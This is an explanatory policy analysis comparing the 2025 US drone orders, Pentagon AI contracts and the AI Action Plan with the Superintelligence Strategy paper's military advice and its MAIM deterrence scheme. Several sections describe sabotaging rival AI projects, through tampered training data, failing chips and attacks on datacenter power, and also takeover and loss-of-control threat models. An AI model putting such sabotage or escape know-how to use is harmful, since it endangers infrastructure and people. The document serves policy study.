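# United States military AI measures of 2025 compared with the Superintelligence Strategy: the AI Action Plan, the drone orders and the AI company contracts

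## The documents compared and what force each has

In the summer of 2025 the United States government set much of its policy on military drones and AI in under seven weeks. President Donald Trump signed an order on drones on 6 June, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth followed it with a memorandum on 10 July. By 14 July his department had announced contracts with four AI companies. On 23 July the White House published a national AI plan with a section on defense.

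Three authors outside government published advice to states on some of the same matters in March 2025, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). They were Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and ask how states can survive one another's attempts to build it. Comparing the texts can show how far the government's measures agree with this advice, but showing what officials had done by late 2026 requires separate evidence.

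### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Superintelligence Strategy has three parts. Deterrence is meant to restrain rival great powers. Nonproliferation is meant to keep advanced chips, model weights (the trained numbers that make up an AI model) and dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states. Competitiveness covers what a state should build for itself, from chip factories to legal rules for AI agents, and includes about a page of advice to armed forces on drones, command and control and cyber offense. Hendrycks and colleagues call deterrence their principal idea and tell readers they may skip from it straight to the conclusion. A government could therefore follow all of the military advice and still reject the paper's core idea.

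Superintelligence Strategy bases its deterrence argument on a common premise in international relations, that no authority stands above states, so each guards its power relative to the others. The paper argues that superintelligence would upset the balance of power more than any single weapon, because its owner could speed up all later military research. It distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without disabling their nuclear deterrents, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would cancel the deterrents themselves. AI might locate every nuclear submarine and mobile launcher, or make a missile shield work, and rivals' survival would then depend on the owner's choices.

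Such a lead could develop quickly. Superintelligence Strategy describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Its example is an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a state building superintelligence endangers every state if it loses control of it, and endangers its rivals if it keeps control. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project in either case. Hendrycks and colleagues give two precedents for this reasoning: Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

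Superintelligence Strategy describes a ladder of actions a state could take to stop a rival's AI project. The lowest step is spying, such as reading the developers' messages. Next is covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly. The higher steps are open cyberattacks on datacenters or the power plants that supply them, then physical strikes, then threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that bids for sole dominance in AI must expect its rivals to disable the project, so if the theory holds, no state will make such a bid.

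Superintelligence Strategy relies heavily on the premise that sabotage is easier than protection. It gives engineering reasons for this. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacenter from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. The paper concedes that AI development may one day need less computing power and fewer large sites, which would make projects harder to find. For that case, it suggests inspections by AI systems that report only whether a site is keeping to its declared limits.

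The name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear condition in which any first strike would bring retaliation in kind. Both require the two sides to keep themselves vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in the 1972 ABM Treaty, and Superintelligence Strategy proposes similar understandings against fortified datacenters. It also recommends placing likely targets far from cities, as was done with nuclear weapons, and making clear in advance which act would bring which response.

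The differences between MAIM and nuclear deterrence are at least as important. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish the use of a weapon that a state already has, whereas MAIM aims to stop a state from finishing one. The response under MAIM can be small, deniable and aimed at machines. The trigger is also much vaguer. Sensors can detect a missile launch, but whether an AI project is "destabilizing" is a matter of judgment, and from outside it may look like a datacenter that serves ordinary customers. Superintelligence Strategy therefore calls for inspections and other forms of transparency. It presents MAIM as a vulnerability on top of the nuclear one, and as a temporary arrangement that would ideally give way to détente and a slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence.

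Deterrence under MAIM requires each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, yet some of the attacks that Superintelligence Strategy recommends are attractive because the victim may mistake them for ordinary bugs, and an unnoticed attack does not deter. The paper also claims that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, which is hard to check. A reader's comment under the Center for AI Safety's newsletter relays Robert Wright's point that, on current projections, a rational adversary should already be sabotaging American projects. The commenter adds that such efforts are apparently absent, and wonders whether adversaries are counting on espionage to gain the upper hand. Covert sabotage would leave few traces, so the lack of reports proves little either way, and MAIM is best read as a proposal combined with a forecast.

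### What each government document can compel

The paper itself binds nobody. The government documents differ widely in force, and some of the events that matter later fall in 2026.

| Date | Document or event | Issuer | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179, which commissioned the Action Plan | President Trump | Directs agencies |
| March 2025 | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | None; private advice |
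| 6 June 2025 | Executive Order 14307, the drone order | President Trump | Directs agencies, within law and appropriations |
| 16 June 2025 | Notice of the OpenAI agreement | Department of Defense | Binds the two parties |
| 10 July 2025 | Drone memorandum | Defense Secretary Hegseth | Binds the department |
| 14 July 2025 | Awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Department of Defense | Each binds its parties, up to a ceiling |
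| 23 July 2025 | America's AI Action Plan | White House | Recommends |
| 27 February 2026 | New OpenAI agreement, amid the department's break with Anthropic | OpenAI and the department | Binds the two parties |
| 29 June 2026 | Memorandum creating one manager for unmanned systems | Department of Defense | Binds the department |

Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* entry defines an executive order as a directive in which the president requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action. The Federal Register's text of *Unleashing American Drone Dominance* (2025) repeatedly uses the word "shall". For example, Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days to expand the Blue UAS List, the Pentagon's list of drones and components cleared for military purchase. Only one of the order's ten sections is about equipping the armed forces, and most of the others concern civil aviation, manufacturing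 and exports. Trump signed a companion order on airspace, Executive Order 14305, the same day.

Even an order has limited force. Several of the duties apply only "to the fullest extent practicable" or to the maximum extent the law permits. The closing section makes the whole order subject to existing law and to the money Congress appropriates. It also says that the order creates no right that a party could enforce in court against the government. A drone manufacturer therefore cannot sue under the order if the defense secretary misses a deadline. The president can dismiss the secretary but does not have to.

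Hegseth addressed the Department of Defense memorandum *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) to senior Pentagon leaders, the commanders of the combatant commands and the directors of defense agencies, all of whom answer to him. In it he directs, authorizes and sets dates. He also rescinds two earlier memoranda, from 2021 and 2022, and a later secretary could rescind his in the same way. He cannot change a statute, however. Congress has restricted military purchases of certain foreign drones and parts since the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, and Hegseth repeatedly limits the new freedoms to equipment that complies with the law. A military official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the rescinded policies had in some cases gone beyond what the 2020 statute required, and Hegseth had the authority to remove those extra restrictions.

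His reach also stops at the edge of the department. He can tell base commanders to work with the Federal Aviation Administration on airspace, but he can't give that agency orders. Nor can he create money, and his covering letter describes the order's investment methods as still under investigation. The memorandum did stay in use. A year later the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) listed both it and the drone order among its references. ("Department of War" is the name the administration has used for the Department of Defense, or DOD, since September 2025.)

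A contract creates duties on both sides, but the sum committed can stay far below the headline value. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists the OpenAI agreement at $200 million, for prototypes of advanced AI for both warfighting and administration, with completion estimated for July 2026. The department committed $1,999,998 at signing, about one percent of that value. OpenAI described the deal as a pilot program with a $200 million ceiling, which is the most the contract may pay out.

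On 14 July the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, for a total of up to $800 million. It did not state whether OpenAI's award was the June agreement or a new one, so adding the June figure to this total may count the same money twice. Contracts can also end early. Fortune (2026) reported in February 2026 that a public conflict between Hegseth and Anthropic had ended with the apparent cancellation of the company's Pentagon contracts, in the same week that OpenAI reached a new agreement with the department.

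The Action Plan has the widest scope and the least force. Three officials wrote it over 180 days under Trump's order of 23 January, according to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page lists the DOD section as one of fifteen under the first of three pillars. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists the measures under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". Breaking Defense, in *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’*, counted about 19 recommendations that mention the DOD, five of which concern the department's internal workings.

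Summaries of the plan often make it sound stronger than it is. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery, in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, correctly calls its contents "nonbinding policy goals" but a few lines later writes that agencies "are directed" to act. CSET's summary also mixes "recommends" with "directs", though it states that the key proposals are only proposals. A recommendation gains force when someone with authority takes it up, as Trump did the day the plan was released, with orders on permits for datacenters, exports of American AI and ideological bias in language models. As CSET describes them, none of these orders was about the plan's section on the DOD.

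### How the comparison works

A recommendation such as "secure the drone supply" is too vague to check, so the comparison breaks each one into specific parts. Here the parts are that the text favors domestic makers, covers components as well as finished aircraft, and applies to military purchases. A recommendation is a match if all its parts appear in the government documents, a partial match if only some do, and an omission if none do. An addition is a measure that the government adopted but the paper did not propose.

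These findings describe published texts, so an omission does not prove that the government is doing nothing, particularly on sabotage and cyber operations, where much of the work is secret and older policies may still apply. A match with the Superintelligence Strategy does not prove that the government has acted, either. Showing that requires later evidence, such as money committed, equipment delivered and rules issued. The legal force of each document matters in judging that evidence, because if the DOD ignores a line of the Action Plan it has declined advice, whereas if it ignores a deadline in the drone order it has failed to carry out an instruction from the president.

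Similar wording does not show that the Superintelligence Strategy influenced the 2025 measures. The paper came out before the drone order, but Trump had commissioned the Action Plan in January, before the paper existed, and the plan's final text followed more than 10,000 responses to a public request for information. Concern about foreign drone parts dates back to at least 2020, as that year's restrictions show. Hegseth justified his memorandum by pointing to the war in Ukraine, where he attributed most of the casualties in 2025 to drones. People who look at the same war and supply chains can reach the same advice independently. Showing influence would require more direct evidence, such as a citation, a draft or an official's testimony.

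The two documents also appear to mean different things by "dominance." Superintelligence Strategy warns against bids for AI dominance, meaning one state's power to decide the fate of its rivals. The Action Plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI, but the passage that Breaking Defense quotes from its introduction is about having the largest AI ecosystem, setting global standards and gaining the economic and military benefits. Under MAIM, what matters is how a rival interprets that goal, and Beijing may or may not see it as a bid for strategic monopoly.

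## March 2025: what the Superintelligence Strategy asked of armed forces

In "Military Strength", the five-paragraph Section 6.1 of Superintelligence Strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues give states three short-term tasks: secure the supply of drones, bring AI into command and control, and bring AI into cyber offense. Command and control covers the people, procedures and systems that commanders use to receive information, make decisions and give orders. Hendrycks and colleagues attach safeguards to some of this advice, but a government could easily take up a task and leave out its safeguard. Counting the safeguards separately gives six parts to look for in the government documents.

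| Part | What a government document would have to contain |
|---|---|
| Supply of drones and parts | A preference for domestic makers that covers components as well as finished aircraft and applies to military purchases |
| Large-scale production | Measures to build or buy drones in large numbers |
| Confidence-building for drones | Hotlines, regular exchanges or similar arrangements with rivals |
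| AI in command and control | Use of AI to help commanders sort information and decide |
| Human approval | A requirement that a person explicitly authorize severe or escalatory attacks |
| AI in cyber offense | Use of AI in the military's own cyberattacks |

Superintelligence Strategy addresses its military advice to states in general and gives no quantities, budgets or deadlines. A match between a US measure and this advice can therefore only mean that the government moved in the direction the paper recommended.

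All six parts rest on the claim that a state can invent a technology and still lose to a rival that uses it better. The Superintelligence Strategy gives the example of tanks, which Britain introduced in World War I. Germany adopted them more systematically and overtook Britain by World War II. The paper cites Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies how military innovations spread, on this point.

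Germany's armored forces did well in 1940 largely because of how the army had organized them, with tanks grouped into divisions that had radios, infantry and air support. An early table in Superintelligence Strategy lists "adapt military organizational structures to diffuse AI" among the hard, open-ended problems and designing a military drone among the easy ones. But Section 6.1 gives no advice on how to reorganize. A government could follow the whole section and still end up like Britain, with the equipment but without the units and habits to use it well.

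### Drones

Hendrycks and colleagues describe drones as cheap, agile, lethal and decentralized, and think no state can keep up militarily without them. Yet many states depend on Chinese manufacturers for key drone and robot components, which China could withhold at a decisive moment. Assembling drones at home would not help, because factories would still need parts such as motors. The test for supply therefore has to include components. Section 6.1 leaves open whether parts from allies would be good enough, but elsewhere the paper calls for domestic drone manufacturing.

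The advice on large-scale production reads more like a forecast. The Superintelligence Strategy calls such production a "near-inevitable step" for any state that wants to defend its position in future wars. At the end of the chapter, it says more directly that competitiveness "requires an expansion of drone manufacturing". It cites studies on the importance of drones by the Center for a New American Security and RAND, two research organizations that work on defense.

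Producing drones on this scale also raises the risk of accidental clashes. Drones that operate partly on their own may stray toward a disputed border or misread an ambiguous signal, and each additional drone makes this more likely. The other side may shoot, and its opponent may treat the shooting as an attack. To defuse such clashes, the Superintelligence Strategy suggests crisis hotlines, routine exchanges and other confidence-building measures, which are arrangements between rivals to prevent misreading and accidental escalation. Over a hotline, one government can tell another that a border crossing was a malfunction. Regular exchanges show officers on each side how the other normally operates, which helps them notice when something has gone wrong.

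The Superintelligence Strategy covers these measures in one sentence, but the rest of its drone advice depends on them. A government that builds thousands of drones without setting up a hotline raises the risk that the strategy was meant to contain. Even a hotline is only as fast as a phone call, so it helps more after an incident than during one, and it is useless if the other side doesn't answer.

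### Command and control, human approval and cyber offense

Commanders now receive more data from land, sea, air and cyberspace than their staffs can read. AI can sort it faster than officers can. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this speed to tempt commanders into relying on automated judgments, but they still recommend the technology because they think it would significantly strengthen a military.

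Militaries often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a machine cannot act until someone agrees. Superintelligence Strategy warns that this approval can shrink to a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept". An officer gets recommendations faster than he can check them. Because most turn out fine and refusing one takes time, he stops checking. The software then effectively decides on each strike, even though a human still formally approves it.

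Hendrycks and colleagues think human approval of every lower-level engagement may matter less than explicit approval of severe or escalatory attacks. They do not explain why, but the clicking problem suggests a reason. Attention is limited, and an officer who has approved 300 minor engagements that day is likely to approve the next one without much thought, even if it could start a war. On this view, a military should save human judgment for the decisions where a mistake would be hardest to reverse.

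Superintelligence Strategy warns of a "flash war", in which a minor AI error leads to destructive reprisals before anyone can intervene. It compares this to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as automated trading programs reacted to one another. In a flash war, one side's system misidentifies a target and fires. The other side's system registers an attack and responds at machine speed, and the first system treats the response as confirmation that a war has begun. After the initial misidentification, both systems may be following their instructions correctly.

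The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because a stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone, while two armed forces have no common authority that could stop them both. The nearest substitute is to require a person to approve escalation, which works fully only if both sides do it.

Under the proposal, somebody has to decide which attacks count as escalatory, but Superintelligence Strategy doesn't define the word. In its example of a drone near a disputed line, shooting the drone down takes little firepower but may set off a crisis. If an AI system does the sorting, the human sees only the attacks it flags, so an escalatory attack that the system misses would go ahead without human review. A workable rule would need criteria that an officer can apply in advance, such as the place, the type of target or the nationality of the people at risk.

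The word "explicit" is important for the comparison because it requires a person to authorize an attack before it happens. A general statement that commanders will exercise judgment would not meet this test, and neither would a system that only lets a person watch and interrupt.

The Superintelligence Strategy's chapter on loss of control makes its command-and-control advice look even riskier. The chapter describes how a society can hand authority to machines through a series of sensible decisions, each justified because it saves time or money. It argues that rivals with AI could then outmatch a government that removed AI from its military. Section 6.1 recommends taking the first of those steps "carefully", with human oversight of key decisions as the main protection.

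Superintelligence Strategy argues in a single sentence that AI hacking systems, being faster and cheaper than human hackers, could greatly expand a military's capacity to attack. It applies its warning about reflexive approval to cyber offense as well. Elsewhere it gives two reasons to expect such attacks to succeed: operators of power grids and water systems may leave software unpatched for years, and an attacker needs to find only one hole. The paper also notes that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, which raises the risk of escalation between great powers. Yet section 6.1 proposes hotlines and exchanges only for drones.

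### The military tasks in the deterrence chapter

Section 6.1 sets out tasks that any defense ministry would recognize. The deterrence chapter, on mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), adds much less familiar ones.

The most clearly military measure in the Superintelligence Strategy is to prepare cyberattacks on rival AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to have these ready so that they do not have to resort to missiles. States would spy on the projects first, which they think would be easy because one unknown flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone would give a foreign intelligence service access to most AI companies. Attackers could then interfere with training or cut off cooling and power. Training results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which makes such attacks harder to recognize.

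In a podcast interview, Hendrycks said he thought that attacking a datacenter's power plant would usually be enough and that missile or bomb strikes would be "pretty needless" (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*).

The power plant is also why the Superintelligence Strategy advises building datacenters in remote places. If the plant also supplies a city, an attack on the datacenter blacks out the city, and limited sabotage begins to look like an attack on the population. Hendrycks compared the advice to the later nuclear age, when planners came to prefer aiming missiles at military bases rather than cities. Armed forces have little say in where datacenters are built, since companies choose the sites and other agencies issue the permits.

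The Superintelligence Strategy also says that states should make their escalation ladder public, so that a rival does not mistake sabotage of a datacenter for the start of a war. It says they should use the threat of sabotage to demand transparency. Its model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. The paper also mentions joint off-switches, which would let several states halt a project together, but does not explain how one would work.

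Superintelligence Strategy opposes trying to protect AI companies against the best foreign spies, though a defense ministry's instinct would be to try. It says that at most US AI companies more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get security clearances. Removing these people would damage the companies, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the secrecy would alarm rivals. They would settle for security that keeps out well-financed terrorists.

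The Superintelligence Strategy treats MAIM as already in place, but Hendrycks was more cautious in the interview that month. He said he was describing "where the world might be at later", and he did not claim that China was talking about such things yet. On his account, the cyberattacks and stated escalation ladders are preparations for a future standoff, so their absence from a 2025 document is weaker evidence of disagreement than the absence of, say, a drone hotline.

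### Do drones count as ordinary weapons?

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend drones partly to give superpowers a safe way to compete. They want superpowers to compete in chip production and drone manufacturing rather than try to be the only state with capable AI. Hendrycks repeated the idea to Frazier and colleagues and cited the Cold War as a precedent, saying that the United States and the Soviet Union kept competing after both had nuclear weapons but that neither tried to gain a nuclear monopoly.

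Earlier, however, Superintelligence Strategy lists "next-generation drones" among the possible superweapons that could give a state "subnuclear dominance", along with AI cyberweapons and devices that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The weapons that section 6.1 tells states to build therefore closely resemble weapons that the paper warns about, and the same goes for AI in cyber offense.

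The Superintelligence Strategy can reasonably be defended, because drones in quantity do not bring a "strategic monopoly". A country whose missile submarines stay hidden can still retaliate, however many drones a rival builds. Drone factories also take time to build and are hard to conceal, so a rival can see the competition coming and respond in kind. In these respects, building drones is very different from having an AI system that designs a decade's worth of weapons in a year.

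But rivals may be alarmed long before anyone threatens their nuclear forces. Superintelligence Strategy predicts that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", and that a state will disable any AI project it considers an unacceptable risk. The prospect of subnuclear dominance may be enough to provoke sabotage. The paper also does not define "next-generation". Much of the difference may lie in software, and an update could then make an ordinary fleet far more dangerous without any change that a satellite could detect.

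Section 6.1 of the Superintelligence Strategy uses a more awkward hypothetical example to show why industrial capacity matters. Superintelligence has produced a plan for a comprehensive missile defense, and how fast a country can build it may depend on the factories it already has. The paper gives such a shield as an example of a route to strategic monopoly, so by its reasoning the industrial strength it recommends also shortens the time between an AI breakthrough and that monopoly.

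The line is therefore clear at the nuclear level but less clear below it. A drone fleet is not a strategic monopoly, but a rival that sees the fleet growing and knows nothing about its software or purpose cannot be sure how large it will become. Exchanges and notifications would help reduce that uncertainty, which is a better reason for them than the stray drone at the border.

### The RAND critique and the replies

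RAND published an early and detailed objection on 13 March. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) found many of the recommendations in *Superintelligence Strategy* sound but doubted that deterrence by sabotage would work. *Superintelligence Strategy* thanks Iskander Rehman in its acknowledgements.

Michael Mazarr restated the objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argued that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither side would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, since there is no obvious threshold for attacking. The threat might even encourage haste, because a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then block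 the attack. Mazarr and his colleagues feared that both sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

MAIM calls for disabling one threatening project, not destroying a country's whole AI industry, so the objection about the number of targets is weaker than it looks. Hendrycks expects cyberattacks on the project's power supplies to disable it. But engineers can repair a power plant, and a company with several campuses can move its work. The attacker may gain weeks when it needs years, and would then have to strike again at a target that is on guard.

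The missing threshold is harder to answer, and other critics found the same problem independently of RAND. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford contrasts the proposal with mutual assured destruction, which he says works partly because it has a clear red line, the nuclear attack itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, tested the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond when someone crosses it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the scheme does not meet the necessary conditions in its current form. The escalation ladder in Superintelligence Strategy ranks acts of sabotage by severity, but does not specify which developments in a rival's AI program would trigger which act.

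Mazarr also thinks the nuclear analogy counts against MAIM. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side had weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate, so neither could win by striking first. MAIM makes the first strike its main tool. He has a point about the mechanism, although defenders of MAIM would answer that the comparison is too severe because their first strike is aimed at machines and may go unnoticed.

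Much of the disagreement is about how quickly superintelligence would arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a sudden jump, in which AI systems take over AI research and a small lead becomes decisive. Mazarr expects many small steps, spread unevenly across fields, because discoveries still have to be tested and goods manufactured. If he is right, no single moment would justify an attack, and no single advance would give one country control over the others. He cites the behavior of both governments as evidence, since neither seems to be acting as if strategic defeat were near. That evidence is limited, because governments could be slow to notice the danger. Mazarr also concedes that a single profound threshold would change the situation.

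His alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep investing in AI, gather intelligence on the other's progress, and prepare its society to withstand AI-enabled attacks. Each would also hide, disperse and harden its AI facilities, whereas MAIM depends on keeping them exposed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also published by RAND, likewise propose to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Fortifying datacenters is therefore closer to what these critics propose than to what Superintelligence Strategy proposes.

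Hendrycks answered the critics in September 2025 with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, written with Adam Khoja, whom the original paper thanks for his close involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway once they saw a rival turning its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so the practical task is to add stabilizing measures. According to a note posted with the essay, Khoja thought it perhaps made the case for deterrence better than the original paper had.

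If states will threaten sabotage whatever anyone advises, critics can't just object that the threat is dangerous. They would have to show that their own measures calm states better. But the reply still leaves the problem of thresholds. It describes the targets as projects that states perceive as imminent threats to their survival, and Rehman and colleagues expect states to misperceive such threats.

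The authors have also been inconsistent about whom the scheme is for. Superintelligence Strategy presents it as a balance that benefits every state. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay written in the voice of MAIM's originators, calls it a framework to "maintain strategic advantage" as well as to prevent escalation, and gives the United States the job of warning rivals. A Chinese reader might accept the first version but would have little reason to accept the second.

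Little of this bears on the drone advice. Mazarr, the deterrence camp's critic at RAND, wants confidence-building measures between the United States and China that would build on the two countries' initial promises of restraint. He and the deterrence camp agree on the general value of such measures, though his would cover AI projects rather than drones.

### The authors' business interests

Two of the three authors had commercial interests in what they advised armed forces to do. Schmidt founded a military drone company in 2023. When the paper came out, Wang led Scale AI, which did defense work for the US government. Large purchases of domestic drones bring business to companies like Schmidt's, and the use of AI in command and control brings business to companies like Wang's. The acknowledgements in Superintelligence Strategy mention neither interest. The introduction to Hendrycks's interview,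 like much other coverage, identifies Schmidt only as a former chief executive of Google.

Hendrycks runs a nonprofit, and he told Frazier and colleagues that he also advises a company. The automatic transcript gives its name as "XR", apparently a mistake for Elon Musk's xAI. xAI was one of the four companies that received Pentagon awards in July 2025.

These interests are a reason to check the advice against other evidence. The war in Ukraine and Congress's existing restrictions on foreign parts both support the advice on drones. The paper offers less independent support for its advice on command and control, which rests mainly on the claim that AI sorts data faster than officers do. The parts about hotlines and human approval would earn the authors' companies little money, and the deterrence scheme could hurt the AI industry because it invites attacks on datacenters.

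The ideas also reached the government directly. CAIS AF, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, built its recommendations for the AI Action Plan around the paper's three parts and submitted them as a public response. The officials who wrote the plan could have drawn on them, but the submission does not show whether anyone in the White House did.

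## June and July 2025: the drone orders

Executive Order 14307 has a mostly civil purpose. Its opening section mentions deliveries, infrastructure inspection, farming and emergency response, but not war. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) summarizes the order in seven points, and only the last concerns the armed forces. Hegseth supplied most of the military detail five weeks later, in his memorandum of 10 July.

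### The civil sections

US rules normally require a drone pilot to keep the aircraft in sight, which prevents most long delivery routes and pipeline inspections. In section 4 of the order, Trump gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) 30 days to propose a rule allowing routine flights beyond the operator's sight, and 240 days to publish the final version. Section 5 requires the FAA to update its plan for fitting civil drones into national airspace. Section 6 creates a pilot program for air taxis and other electric aircraft that take off vertically. State, local and tribal governments apply together with a company, and the federal government chooses at least five projects. The program ends three years after the first project starts, unless the transportation secretary extends it.

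In Section 8, Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to review its export controls and amend them where appropriate, so that American companies could sell civil drones to foreign partners faster. He also told several agencies, including the DOD, to support such sales with loans, insurance and other help. The military advice in Superintelligence Strategy has no counterpart to these civil aviation and export measures, so they count as additions. They could still help the military, since a company that sells inspection drones at home and abroad can spread the cost of its factory over more aircraft.

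The order's only instruction to use AI concerns the waivers that operators need from the FAA to depart from the standard rules for small drones. Trump gave the agency 120 days to start using AI tools that find similar past applications and suggest consistent safety conditions. The tools should also help it identify types of flight that come up often enough for a general rule to replace the waivers. Elsewhere, the order calls for the FAA's test ranges to support "increasingly autonomous operations", but it contains no rule on autonomous weapons and nothing on when an armed drone may act without a person's approval.

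### Section 848 and the Blue UAS List

Sections 7 and 9 relate directly to the paper's advice to secure the supply of drones. Section 7 directed all federal agencies to prefer US-made drones as far as the law permits. It also gave the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that reviews the security of government suppliers, 30 days to publish a list of foreign companies that pose supply-chain risks. The Commerce Department had 90 days to act against foreign control of the drone supply chain, through steps such as new rules and investigations.

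Section 7 mainly added deadlines, since much of this work was already due or under way. The law firm Wiley Rein noted in *New Drone Executive Orders Seek to Bolster U.S. Innovation and Airspace Security* (2025) that Congress had already required the list of suppliers in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024. The Commerce Department also had a regulation pending.

Section 9 builds on section 848 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, which bars the DOD from buying or operating drones made in China or by Chinese companies. Section 848 also bars drones made elsewhere if they contain Chinese flight controllers, radios, data links, cameras or the gimbals that hold them, or if they use Chinese ground control systems or operating software. These components steer the aircraft or handle its data, so a hostile maker could use them to spy or interfere.

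Section 848 does not name motors or batteries, so a drone with a Chinese motor can comply with it. The section protects better against spying than against the embargo that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

The Blue UAS program grew out of this statute. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Exempts Certain Drones and Components from Covered List* (2026) says the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, launched the program in 2020 with a handful of secure models. To get onto the Blue UAS list, a drone goes through cybersecurity and hardware assessments. Holland & Knight's *FCC Exempts Certain Drones From Covered List* (2026) adds that reviewers look at its software, supply chain and data handling, and that its maker must not appear on the Security Council's list of risky suppliers.

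A drone could comply with section 848 but be missing from the list because it had not gone through this review, and even a listed drone could need an exception to policy before it flew at a military base. In section 9, Trump told Hegseth to add all compliant drones and critical components to the list as far as practicable, update it every month and let listed drones fly at every installation. Compliant drones from US companies get priority. The department may waive section 848 only when a mission absolutely requires it. Trump also wanted each military service to identify programs that drones could replace at lower cost or with greater lethality.

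The same day, Trump signed a companion order on the threat from drones at home. *Restoring American Airspace Sovereignty* (Federal Register, 2025) cites smuggling by drug cartels, flights over military bases and the danger to crowds. Trump set up a task force and told the FAA to write a long-delayed rule restricting flights over sensitive sites. He also asked officials whether the laws that let agencies act against drones should cover borders, large airports and military facilities. This order too goes beyond *Superintelligence Strategy*, whose advice to armed forces covers acquiring drones but not stopping them.

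### The memorandum of 10 July

Hegseth rescinded two memoranda, which contained guidance on applying section 848 and rules on exceptions to the Blue drone policy. He instead moved many decisions down the chain of command. The new freedoms in the Department of Defense memorandum apply mostly to small drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms), which the Pentagon calls Groups 1 and 2.

Colonels and Navy captains may now buy, test and train with small drones that comply with the law, including laboratory prototypes and drones that troops build from permitted parts. These officers cannot delegate this authority, and they must keep such drones off the department's networks.

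After a brigade tests a new American drone, the first general above the brigade's colonel may approve a large purchase and certify the drone for the Blue UAS List, using a checklist from the Defense Innovation Unit. Every US unit may then buy it and fly it at any base. Drones from permitted foreign countries and unfamiliar domestic drones with complex supply chains follow a separate process. Several bodies, including the Defense Innovation Unit, the military departments and Special Operations Command, may each certify these without asking the others, and they must answer within 14 days.

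These rules should fill the list much faster, but they also let officers who want a drone vouch for it. A general with a checklist cannot easily find out who made a chip inside a radio. Hegseth's main safeguard is a later audit by the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees the department's suppliers. The agency takes over the list and checks a sample of vendors. A banned part could reach many units before an audit found it. Hegseth's covering letter says that "our major risk is risk-avoidance", so he seems to have accepted this kind of risk knowingly.

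He also allowed limited purchases of banned equipment. Colonels may buy the "absolute minimum quantities" of it for research, training and testing, and generals may buy it for a few purposes such as counterterrorism and electronic warfare. Troops training to counter Chinese drones need some to practice against, so these exceptions do little to weaken the preference for American suppliers.

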